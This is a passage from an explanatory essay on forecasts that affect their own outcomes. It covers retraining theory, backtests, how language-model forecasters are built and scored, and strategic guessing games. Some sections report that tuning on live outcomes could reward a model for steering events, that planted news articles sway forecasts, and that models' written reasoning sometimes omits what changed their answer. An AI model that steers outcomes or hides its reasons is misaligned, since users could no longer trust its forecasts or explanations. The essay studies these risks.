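with values above 1 counted as 1 and values below 0 counted as 0. There is still exactly one correct forecast, 0.5. If the office happens to start close to it, at 0.55, its next forecasts are 0.44, 0.572, 0.414, 0.604 and 0.376. Each miss is now 1.2 times the one before. By the fourteenth round the forecasts have hit the limits, and from then on the office alternates between announcing that overflow is impossible, after which it always happens, and announcing that it is certain, after which it never does.

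On this curve, hospitals overflow in every wave if nobody publishes a forecast. An office that began by extrapolating would therefore alternate from the start, forecasting 1, then 0, then 1 again.

The paper's main theorem explains the difference between the two curves. It uses three quantities:

- *ε*, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
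- *γ* measures how sharply the error curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values.
- *β* limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the parameters or the data change.

Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if the sensitivity ε is less than γ/β, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error and a single published number, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, meaning a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than the forecast moved. The sensitivity is the steepness of the response curve, which is 0.6 for the first public and 1.2 for the second, so only the first meets the condition.

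Retraining can still succeed when the condition that guarantees success is not met. Perdomo and his co-authors show only that it can fail once any of the theorem's assumptions is missing. The outcome depends largely on how the office updates its forecast. If it moved only halfway from its last forecast to the latest frequency, even the second public would lead it to 0.5. Starting from 0.9, its forecasts would be 0.46, 0.504 and 0.4996. The halfway rule works here because the public reacts against the forecast, which corrects any overshoot. If the public amplified forecasts just as strongly, as depositors might in a bank run, moving halfway would only slow the drift away from the correct value.

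Retraining can also converge on a model whose predictions cause harm. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, more of those patients die, and a model fitted to the new records will again give similar patients a high risk.

### Why more past data may not help

An office could try to skip the rounds of trial and error by estimating the response curve from old records. The office in the original example can't do this, because it published nothing in those years and its records contain only one point on the curve. But many forecasters have years of published forecasts, and with enough of them it seems they should be able to work out how people react.

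Forecasters base their forecasts on conditions that also affect the outcome, so past records may not show how much the forecasts themselves mattered. Suppose an office has always published a forecast of 0.2 before mild waves and 0.7 before severe ones, and that hospitals overflowed in 38% of the mild waves and 53% of the severe ones. Perhaps nobody pays attention to the office, and those percentages are simply the risks in the two kinds of wave. Or perhaps people react as strongly as in the original example, and the risks would have been 50% and 95% without any forecast. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but they imply different outcomes if the office changed what it publishes before each kind of wave.

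| | Mild wave, 0.2 published | Severe wave, 0.7 published | Severe wave, 0.4 published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Each ten points published lower the risk by six | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

If the office collects a million more waves under its old practice, it can estimate the first two columns to several decimal places but still cannot estimate the third. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove this in general. If a fixed rule determines the forecast from the conditions, the forecast never changes while the conditions stay the same, so no one can identify its effect on the outcome from the data without further assumptions.

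Some forecasters can estimate the effect of their own forecasts without running an experiment. If an office publishes only "high" or "low" and switches at a set number of early cases, it can compare waves just above the cutoff with waves just below it. The conditions are almost the same but the forecasts differ, so a jump in the outcome at the cutoff shows the forecast's effect. This works only near the cutoff unless the effects of the conditions and the forecast simply add together. If they do, and the forecast's effect is linear, a very intricate prediction rule can also help, because its forecasts vary in ways that the simpler direct effect of the conditions cannot explain. Choosing some forecasts at random would avoid these assumptions, but a public office may have good reasons not to.

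All of these methods need a record of what the forecaster predicted in each case, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues urge organisations to keep one. They tested the methods on census data about income, adding simulated reactions to predictions. When a fixed rule had produced the old predictions, a model that took those predictions as an extra input did worse on new data than a model that ignored them. It did better when the old predictions were random, complex or limited to a few values. The model that ignored the predictions got worse as the simulated reactions got stronger. Because the researchers programmed the reactions, the experiment tests the statistical method but doesn't measure how strongly real people react.

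### What retraining needs

Retraining avoids the problem of old records because the office publishes new numbers and sees what happens, but it requires many events. With a hundred waves in a round, the measured frequency will typically be off by about five percentage points through chance alone. Ten rounds of that size would take a thousand years for an office that sees one wave a year. A bank that scores thousands of loan applicants every month could finish in less than a year.

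Chance errors also carry over from round to round, because the office publishes the number it measured, errors included, and people react to that. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how these errors build up. If *V* is the variance of the current forecast, *g* is the slope of the step from one forecast to the next, and σ² is the variance due to the latest sample, then for a single number their result is

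V_next = g²V + σ².

In the hospital example, *g* is −0.6. After many rounds, *V* settles at about σ² / (1 − 0.36), or 1.56 times the variance from one round's sample. The typical error is therefore 25% larger than the office would calculate from its latest hundred waves. If *g* were −0.9, the typical error would be more than twice what the office would calculate.

In one simulation by Gao and colleagues, a lender sets interest rates using predicted risk, and higher rates drive away the safest borrowers. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. When they fitted the model once and ignored the feedback, the intervals contained the stable value in 82% of repetitions under mild feedback and in only 4.4% under strong feedback. In about 95% of repetitions, the same intervals contained the value that a single fit estimates, so they were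 calculated correctly but for the wrong value.

Retraining fixed most of this, even without correcting for errors from earlier rounds. Coverage of the stable value reached 95% under mild feedback and 92% under strong feedback, and correcting for the earlier errors raised the second figure to 97%. A single fit covered the stable value 80% of the time in a simulation based on educational data, and 85% of the time in another where a program learned to send questions to a fast or a slow mode of a language model. Correcting for earlier errors made little difference in either simulation because the feedback was weak.

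To make the correction, a forecaster must know how the data respond to small changes in the model. Gao and colleagues knew this in their education and language-model simulations because they had set the rules. When the response is unknown, they propose using slightly altered versions of the model and comparing the results. This requires more rounds of real-world use, which they acknowledge may be expensive in areas such as public policy.

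Even with unlimited data, retraining would not settle on the correct forecast if the audience kept changing. The theorem by Perdomo and his co-authors assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of when it is used or what came before. Under this assumption, a public that has lived through three false alarms reacts to the fourth warning exactly as it did to the first. If trust in the health office fell by half after a few rounds, the correct forecast would move from 0.56 to 0.69, and retraining would have to start moving towards the new value. If trust changed in every round, the latest data would always reflect an earlier level of trust.

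An economist who forecasts whether there will be a recession next year has neither many rounds of forecasts to learn from nor a stable audience. If the economist publishes a forecast of 70%, the outcome is very weak evidence of the true probability after that forecast, and no evidence of what the probability would have been after a forecast of 40%.

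## How language models learn to forecast without seeing their own effect

A trend line fitted to old hospital records can't account for a forecast's effect if no forecast was published when those records were made. Language models also lack this evidence, because developers mostly build and test them for forecasting in ways that never show a model the effects of its own forecasts. Their training text includes accounts of bank runs, traffic warnings and the Lucas critique, but reading about other people's forecasts doesn't show a model what its own forecasts change.

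### From training text to a probability

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Training adjusts the model to reduce

−Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens),

a total that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The collection is complete before training begins. If the next word in an old news report is "overflowed", it stays "overflowed" whether the model gave it a probability of 90% or 1%. The model's prediction can't affect the answer at this stage. The model therefore learns how often things happened under past forecasting practice, which is the wrong quantity for a forecaster who is about to publish.

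The training text contains many forecasts by other people, along with what happened next, so a model can learn that alarming traffic warnings sometimes empty the roads. But, as with the office that always published 0.7 before severe waves, a forecast's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the situation. Newer collections of text also include forecasts by earlier language models, some of which may have changed events. Next-token training doesn't identify these forecasts as the work of the model's predecessors.

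Developers can then tune the model on forecasting questions whose answers they already know. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, using two fairly small models and 9,800 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, a model read summaries of earlier news and produced two forecasts, each with its reasoning. The researchers ranked the two by their distance from the known outcome, so a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8% if the event hadn't happened. They then trained the model to prefer the reasoning behind the closer forecast.

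On 2,300 later questions, the average squared error fell from 0.221 to 0.200 for one model and from 0.212 to 0.197 for the other. Versions tuned on randomly ordered pairs did significantly worse, so the models had learned something from the outcomes. But every outcome in the training set was settled before the models wrote their forecasts, so again the forecasts couldn't have affected the answers. A company could instead publish its forecasts, wait for the outcomes and tune on those. This would be a form of retraining, so it would also need many events and a stable audience. It could also reward a model for steering outcomes as well as predicting them.

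Many systems search for recent news before they answer a question. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, describe a typical design. The model writes search queries, a search program finds articles, and the model rates their relevance and summarises the best ones. The model then reasons to a probability several times, and the system reports the median. The current forecast can't change articles that are already published, but an earlier forecast may have. An article might report that earlier forecast, or mention that people are staying home because of it. When a model reads such articles, it can come across traces of its own influence, though it may have no way to recognise them.

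The model samples the probability it reports, picking at random among likely tokens. When Lu and Zhang ran the same forecaster twice on the same questions, its answers differed by six percentage points on average. The forecast can affect the outcome once someone reads it. By then the model has finished running, so it learns nothing from what the reader does unless the developers later feed the outcome back to it.

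### What a backtest rewards

The most trustworthy way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait. This can take months or years, so developers often use a *backtest*, which asks about settled events while withholding later information. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), AI forecasting startups replay the same past questions as often as they like, changing a bot's instructions and information to see what improves its forecasts.

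A backtested forecast can't affect its outcome, so ignoring influence doesn't hurt a model's score, but allowing for it can make the score much worse. Suppose a developer is choosing between two models for the hospital example, one that extrapolates 90% and one that uses the response curve to forecast 56.25%. The developer backtests both on the old waves, when nobody had published a forecast beforehand.

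| Forecast | Average squared error on the old waves | Average squared error once the office publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.522 |
| 56.25% | 0.204 | 0.246 |

The developer would choose the first model, and the health office would then publish the much worse forecast. The second model could avoid this only by detecting the backtest and answering 90% there. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a bot to improve its backtest score will therefore tend to remove any allowance for the forecast's own influence, without meaning to or seeing any sign of a problem.

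Backtests also have more familiar problems, which tend to make models look better than they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on questions that have already resolved can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The paper found that answers could be inferred in a similar way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another. Searches limited by date also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known because of the pandemic.

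### How good the forecasts are

Live contests avoid these leaks, and language models now do well in them. The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which make up half of the benchmark. The other half is generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

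The evidence that these systems match superforecasters is that tests found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Assuming equal accuracy, the one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a real difference could still exist. The organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so they use a statistical adjustment to compare people and models that answered different questions.

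Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, its head, Warren Hatch, points out that the newer models were given none of the questions the superforecasters answered. He wants both sides to answer the same questions at the same time with the same information. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself confirmed the lack of overlap and said its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

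The forecasting website Metaculus gives people and bots the same questions. In spring 2026, its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, which Metaculus reports as not statistically significant, down from about 20 points a year earlier. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead fell to 0.26 points by summer, also far from significant. In the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times cautions that these human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the contest covers only four months.

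These results make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to very good human forecasters on short-term questions, but they are much weaker evidence about performative questions. An entry in a live contest could in principle change the outcome being forecast, since it is still open, but few people are likely to act on one bot's entry. For example, one Metaculus Cup question was about the price of oil, which a contest entry is unlikely to have moved. If the response curve is flat, a forecaster that understands its influence perfectly should give the same answer as one that has never considered it, so we can't tell them apart by their scores.

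A few performative questions would barely change this. Suppose a test of 300 questions included three on which publication mattered as much as in the hospital example. If a model didn't account for its influence on those three, its squared error would rise by about 0.28 on each, but its average over the whole test would rise by less than 0.003. That is about an eighth of the improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from tuning their first model, and chance variation can easily hide a difference this small.

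High scores are still relevant to part of the problem. Another question in the cup was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and answering it well requires some understanding of how governments and voters react to events. The same understanding would help a forecaster guess how people will react to a forecast, but not who will see it.

### Not knowing the audience

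A health office at least knows when it is publishing. A language model usually receives only the user's question, which may be the same whether the user is curious, writing a newspaper article or running the hospital. Many copies of the model may also be answering the same question for different people.

The correct forecast therefore depends on how many residents see it. If only a share *s* of residents see the forecast and react as before, while everyone else carries on as normal, the risk of overflow is 0.9 − 0.6*sp* and the correct forecast is 0.9/(1 + 0.6*s*). If one resident in a hundred asks the model, the correct forecast is 89.5%. If half of them ask, it is 69%. If everyone asks, it is 56.25%, because private conversations with every resident have the same combined effect as a public announcement.

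Copies of a model can act like one publisher because they give similar answers. Two runs of Lu and Zhang's forecaster differ by six points on average, so a million readers would get much the same message. Different companies' systems may agree too. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked two of them for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Alexander also expects people to trust and cite well-known AI forecasters more readily than human ones, which would increase the AI forecasters' influence.

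To account for the influence of other copies, a copy of a model would have to predict their answers, and models seem to have little special insight into their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models could predict their own behaviour on a range of evaluations. Even when a model saw the exact questions, the correlation between its predictions and its measured behaviour averaged only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. When given records of a model's past behaviour, a different model predicted that behaviour better than the model itself did. In forecasting, which these evaluations didn't test, a copy could use its own answer as a guide to the others' answers, but it would also need the number of other copies, which the conversation doesn't provide.

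### Meeting its own forecast in the news

A model that searches the news may find a report of its own earlier forecast and count it as new evidence. Suppose a model starts from even odds and finds evidence that raises the probability of an event to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A newspaper then reports the 60% without saying where it came from. If another copy of the model finds both the original evidence and the article, and gives them equal weight, it will multiply the odds by 1.5 twice and arrive at 69%, even though the article contains no new evidence about the event. With three such articles, it would reach 84%.

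This error can occur even when the forecast has no effect on the outcome, as with rain. It becomes worse if people react to the forecast, because the copies would publish a more extreme number than the evidence supports and the public would respond to it.

Lu and Zhang's experiment suggests how easily repetition might sway a model. They took 500 settled questions from ForecastBench and built forecasters on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The forecasters searched 17.4 million news articles, to which the researchers added fabricated ones supporting one answer. Of the forecasts that had been below 50%, 56% rose above it after a single article favouring "yes" was added. Five such articles raised the average forecast by 13 to 22 percentage points more than five balanced articles on the same topic did.

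The articles' supposed publisher made almost no difference to the models' forecasts, which shifted by an average of 21 to 22 points whether the label named a major news agency, an obscure website or one of the most common outlets in the collection. Even without fabricated articles, one forecaster's average forecast rose from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five, although only 15% of the events happened. These models treated more coverage as stronger evidence, largely regardless of whether the sources were independent.

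The experiment is only indirect evidence about a model that encounters its own forecast. Fabricated news from other people differs from a report of a forecast, and the researchers had told the model that wrote the articles not to mention forecasts or probabilities. A larger model might also be better at detecting that five articles share one source.

Similar loops could form through prediction markets. Paleka and colleagues warn that models may find human forecasts in their training text or search results and copy them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that if an AI anchors to market prices, its forecasts will move whenever the market does. AI systems now bet on these markets too. FutureSearch, one of the companies whose forecasts Alexander tried, has used its system to invest $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi. If a system's bets move a price and the system later treats that price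 as other people's opinion, it is using evidence that partly reflects its own earlier forecast.

A user may not be able to tell from a model's explanation what influenced its forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed influential articles from the prompt of a forecasting model with 8 billion parameters. In 23% of the cases where this changed the forecast substantially, the written reasoning did not reflect the change. When the researchers inserted misleading articles, the reasoning left out their influence only about 3% of the time.

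### Mistaking its own words for evidence

A model's own output can also cause errors later in the same answer. In the 2021 paper *Shaking the Foundations*, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this kind of error in models that learn to predict sequences and then produce parts of them.

Suppose half of all waves are severe, and a model learns from bulletins by health officials who have seen confidential hospital figures. The officials write "we expect a severe wave" before 90% of severe waves and 10% of mild ones, so a wave that follows this sentence is severe 90% of the time. The model hasn't seen the hospital figures. When it writes a bulletin, it imitates the officials and produces the sentence about half the time. If it then continues as if an official had written the sentence, it will estimate the risk of a severe wave at 90%, although the risk is still 50%.

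The officials' sentence was evidence because the officials knew something, whereas the model's sentence is evidence only of what the model wrote. Ortega and colleagues proposed that a model should treat its own outputs as interventions, like the "do" in do(publish *p*), so that it would not count a sentence it had produced as new evidence about the world.

This analysis applies most directly to a model that has only learned to imitate text. Tuning on resolved questions partly corrects the error, because training penalizes the worse forecasts a model makes when it gives its own words too much weight. The error may also grow less during reasoning in some current forecasters. When Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter model answer before writing any reasoning, its answer was mostly the same as the one it gave after reasoning.

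### The case that prediction can't solve this

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that a more capable model would not be enough to close these gaps, because the problem lies in how developers build AI systems of all kinds. They call this approach solipsistic because it treats the world as something that doesn't respond. In particular, they object to the assumption of *exogeneity*, that the process generating the data is independent of what the system does. They say developers make this assumption when they train on fixed text, tune against fixed measures of quality and test on fixed benchmarks.

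They conclude that a system can undermine itself by getting better at its training task, because people adapt to it and the patterns it learned disappear. This happens with the hospital forecasts, where a model's error on the old waves falls but its error after publication rises as it moves from 56.25% towards 90%. But the formal version of the argument assumes that people's adaptations harm the system's performance, so it doesn't cover self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause withdrawals that make the forecast more accurate.

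An obvious response is that a system could predict the adaptations too. Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why it can't do this from past data:

- *Novelty*: a new system creates situations that have never existed, so no record shows how people behave once it is in wide use and they know about it.
- *Reflexivity*: people who expect a system to predict them may respond to the prediction, so making it changes the situation.
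- *Combinatorial explosion*: the number of possible combinations of what people, institutions and other algorithms might do is too large to model.

They also argue that even a system that could predict everyone's reactions would have no right to steer society on its own, but that argument is about legitimacy, not forecasting.

The three reasons don't matter equally for a single public forecast. Novelty is a serious problem when a system is first used, but records of people's reactions then accumulate and may help if the audience doesn't change too quickly. Reflexivity doesn't by itself prevent a correct forecast, because a continuous response curve always has a fixed point. It does more damage when people try to outguess the forecaster. Combinatorial explosion matters less here than for a system that acts among many others over a long period, because the health office only needs to predict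 how the overall risk changes with the published number, not what each resident will do.

Trivedi and colleagues propose replacing fixed tests, whose cases come from a distribution *D* such as the old hospital waves, with *dynamic evaluation*. In a dynamic test, people or programs adapt to the system's way of acting, π, so the cases come from a distribution D_π that depends on π. For a health forecaster, the test would include a public that reads each forecast and decides whether to go out.

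Such a test is hard to design. The simulated public has to adapt realistically, and if it also tries to predict the forecaster, the designers have to decide how many steps of mutual guessing to include. They also have to specify what kind of stable outcome they are looking for and make scores comparable between systems. Trivedi and colleagues say that no existing method meets all these requirements. Their position paper doesn't measure how well any forecasting model handles its own influence.

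### Can models allow for feedback when asked?

This argument faces two good objections. First, language models can describe feedback when asked, so a user could tell a model that its forecast will be public and ask it to account for the reaction. A capable model that also had the hospital's response curve could find 56.25% with one line of algebra. Second, most forecasts have so little influence that ignoring it does no harm.

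Sarfati and colleagues' findings suggest that a model's reasoning could include a paragraph about how people might react to a forecast without that paragraph changing the number it predicts. The model might also have taken the reaction into account before it wrote anything. The written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of whether the model adjusted its forecast for feedback, and comparing the forecasts themselves would be better.

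*Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) comes closest to doing this. It uses the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that market prices affect the businesses they are supposed to measure. A rising share price, for example, can help a company raise money and so justify a higher price. Park gave three models 36 or 60 months of share prices and earnings from two periods of boom and bust, 1996–2001 and 2004–2009. The models had to predict whether the market would rise or fall the following month. Park removed dates and names to make the models less likely to recognise the periods. Some versions of the prompt also included an explanation of Soros's theory and how it applies at each stage of a boom and bust.

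| Model | 36 months of data, no theory | 36 months, full theory | 60 months of data, no theory | 60 months, full theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 50.7% | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.2% | 56.9% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 56.9% | 57.6% | 59.0% |

Each figure is the percentage of 144 months in which a model got the direction right. The theory helped GPT-5 with the longer history, hurt it with the shorter one, and made little difference to the other two models. GPT-5's gain of about six points amounts to nine more correct months. Park treats the differences between models as informative but reports no significance tests, and chance could explain much of the pattern.

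Park's study is also a backtest. The models were predicting markets from before they existed, so they had to account for how other investors influenced prices, but not for any influence from their own forecasts. Park suggests telling the model that it is a participant in the market, but leaves this for future work.

The objection that most forecasts have little influence is correct but incomplete. A person who privately asks about next month's oil price is unlikely to change it. Trivedi and colleagues answer a similar objection by citing recommendation systems that increase political polarisation and pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high. These cases suggest that algorithms can change their environment, but neither involves a forecasting model that misjudged the effect of its own forecast.

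Forecasts could affect their own outcomes more often as they get cheaper. Alexander's forecast about respiratory infections took five minutes and cost $8, whereas one from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. More of the people who consult a forecaster may then be able to affect the outcome. Alexander also asked about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his movement is spending money and effort to bring about. The two systems' estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He was dismayed but didn't give up, because he thought the question was not one such systems are good at. If he and others had believed the forecasts and stopped working on the treaty, the forecasts would have made it slightly less likely.

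No published experiment appears to test directly whether language models adjust for the publication of their own forecasts. A simple test would ask a model each question several times, saying in one version that nobody will see the answer and in others that a thousand or a million people will. The questions would cover events that alarming forecasts make less likely, events that they make more likely, and events that they can't affect, such as the weather. As the stated audience grew, a model that accounted for its influence would lower its forecast for the first kind of event, raise it for the second and keep it the same for the third. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that language models fail to account for their own influence rests on how developers train and test them, and on indirect evidence from small models and market backtests.

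## Predicting people who know they are being predicted

To account for the effect of a public forecast, a forecaster has to predict how people will react to it. This is harder when people know they are being predicted, because they can try to work out the prediction and use it. Some people conform to the prediction because they trust it. Some defy it by doing the opposite. Others try to do whatever benefits them most given the prediction, and don't care whether it comes true.

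A forecast becomes self-fulfilling when people conform to it and self-defeating when they defy it. People who try to profit from it can push the outcome either way, as the depositors in a bank run and the drivers in Los Angeles did.

### A bet on one man's words

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, settled bets on his own behaviour in October 2025. People on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had bet on which words would come up during the company's earnings call. According to DL News, Armstrong said at the end of the call that he had been "a little distracted because I was tracking the prediction market" about the call. He then closed with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Fortune (2025) reported that these words had appeared in bets on whether he would say them, and Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction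 Market Vulnerability* (2025) describes them as part of an $84,000 betting market.

A trader who had studied transcripts of earlier calls would have had the same problem as the health office. The transcripts could show how often Armstrong mentioned Web3 when discussing the business, but not how often he would mention it because people had bet on it.

Armstrong made the "yes" side of these bets win, and he could just as easily have made it lose by keeping quiet. Someone in his position who was willing to bet would have a reason to prove the market wrong. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an executive says a certain word, and it costs 20 cents. The executive can buy it, say the word and gain 80 cents. Betting against the word and staying silent would gain only 20 cents. If the contract costs 80 cents, the executive gains more by betting against the word and staying silent.

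An executive who cares only about money will therefore say the word when the price is below 50 cents and stay silent when it is above. This is nearly the same response curve as in the lockdown example, where no single forecast was correct. In practice, the executive's purchases would move the price, and a small market limits how much anyone can win. But a forecaster who saw only the outcomes could not tell this executive from one who enjoyed defying the market.

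### Guessing what others will guess

Most people don't control the outcome alone, so they also have to predict one another. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes John Maynard Keynes's 1936 comparison of professional investing to a newspaper contest. Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choice was closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignored the faces and tried to guess what average opinion would expect average opinion to be.

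Economists later turned this into a game with numbers. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. *Level-k reasoning* describes players by how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, and such players average 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33 and so picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. In general, a level-*k* player picks

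50 × (2/3)^k.

If everyone continues this reasoning indefinitely, everyone picks 0. This is the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

Zero is still a bad guess against ordinary people. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, the average guess was about 37. Two thirds of that is about 24.5, so a player who picked 24 in a large group would have done very well. A guess of 0 would have been further off than a guess of 33, which takes only one step of reasoning. The best guess depends on how far the other players reason, which can't be worked out from the equilibrium.

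*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how clever players can misjudge other people's reasoning. In its model, people mostly see others who reason about as deeply as they do, as they might in a social media feed, and take them as typical. Everyone then overestimates how deeply the whole group reasons. If the true average is 1.5 steps of reasoning and each step of difference halves the chance of seeing someone, people play as if the average were 3. The deepest reasoners misjudge the group most and can lose to moderate ones. A forecaster who talks mainly to other forecasters could make the same mistake by expecting the public to read a forecast as carefully as forecasters do.

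A forecaster of the guessing game who publishes the expected average faces the feedback directly. Suppose that half the players ignore the forecast and average 37, while the other half believe it and pick two thirds of the published number. If the forecaster publishes 37, the believers pick about 25 and the average drops to about 31. With a share *s* of believers, a correct forecast *m* has to satisfy

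m = (1 − s) × 37 + s × (2/3)m.

| Share of players who believe the forecast | Correct forecast of the average |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Half | 27.75 |
| Nine in ten | 9.25 |
| All | 0 |

So the equilibrium is the correct public forecast only if everyone believes it. In every other row, the forecaster needs to know how many people believe the forecast and how the rest will play.

In some situations, one extra step of reasoning reverses the outcome. Suppose officials predict a traffic jam. Level-0 drivers ignore the forecast and drive as usual. Level-1 drivers expect the others to drive, so they stay home. Level-2 drivers expect the others to stay home, so they drive. If everyone is level-1, the roads are empty and the forecast is wrong, but if everyone is level-2, the jam happens as predicted. Real drivers are a mixture, so the size of the jam depends on how many drivers are at each level.

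### How language models play the guessing game

To forecast such reactions, a language model has to judge how far ahead people think. Older models usually guessed lower than people do. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) had four models play a two-player version for 25 rounds each and compared the results with earlier data on 132 students and 130 professionals who knew game theory.

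| Player | Average guess | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.3 |
| Professionals | 27.7 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.7 |

With two players, the lower number always wins because it is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 can't lose. About 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals picked 0, but none of the models did. Trencsenyi and colleagues suspect that the models had learned from texts about larger groups, where 0 is not an obvious answer. A model's low average guess can thus come from repeating familiar reasoning about the game, even when that reasoning doesn't fit the two-player version.

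Telling the models whom to imitate helped only a little. GPT-4o guessed 14 on average when told to play as a first-year student and 10.5 as a professor of game theory. The difference was in the right direction but less than half as large as that between the real groups, and both averages were far too low.

Models from later in 2025 adjusted better to their opponents. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the standard game to 28 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was told that its opponents were humans, other AI models, or AI models like itself, and answered 50 times under each description. Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AI than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI.

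A guess of 20 is quite good against people who average 37, since the target would be about 24.5. Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness, but the evidence for that is weak. Telling the models that their opponents were like them, instead of just AI, lowered the average guess by only about one point. Self-awareness isn't needed to explain the much larger gap between guesses against human and AI opponents, since training text often describes machines as more logical than people. The game is also famous, so the models may have memorized what people usually guess. No real opponents took part, and the models had nothing to win or lose.

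### Whether models adjust as they learn about others

People change their behaviour as they find out how others behave, and a forecaster who publishes repeatedly has to account for those changes. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June, argues that models instead use a level of reasoning that depends on the type of game and then stays fixed. The study tested only the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and varied settings such as the randomness of the models' word choice.

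The models played the guessing game only once, so the evidence for a fixed level across rounds comes from a different game. Four players each get 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing benefits the group, but each player does better by keeping their tokens. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less each round. In the data that Teo used, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contribution rose slightly instead, at every model size.

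A model with a fixed level of reasoning would behave this way, but so might a model trained to be cooperative. In a separate test, Teo told the largest model what the other players had contributed on average, and it raised its own contribution by about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for each extra token in that average, much as many people do. The model seems to have been able to respond reasonably to others' behaviour, but not to have done so as the game went on.

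This result probably doesn't fully carry over to current models. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and the largest version studied is small by current standards. That version almost always contributed as usual in the announced last round, when a selfish player would keep everything. Teo notes that bigger models in another 2026 benchmark did stop cooperating in the last round, so planning backwards from the end may require more capable models.

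Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B). They designed one new game and altered three known ones so that models could not just recall published answers and each level of reasoning led to a different move. In one game, two players each request between 50 and 70 units and receive what they request, plus a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly two less than the other player. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on.

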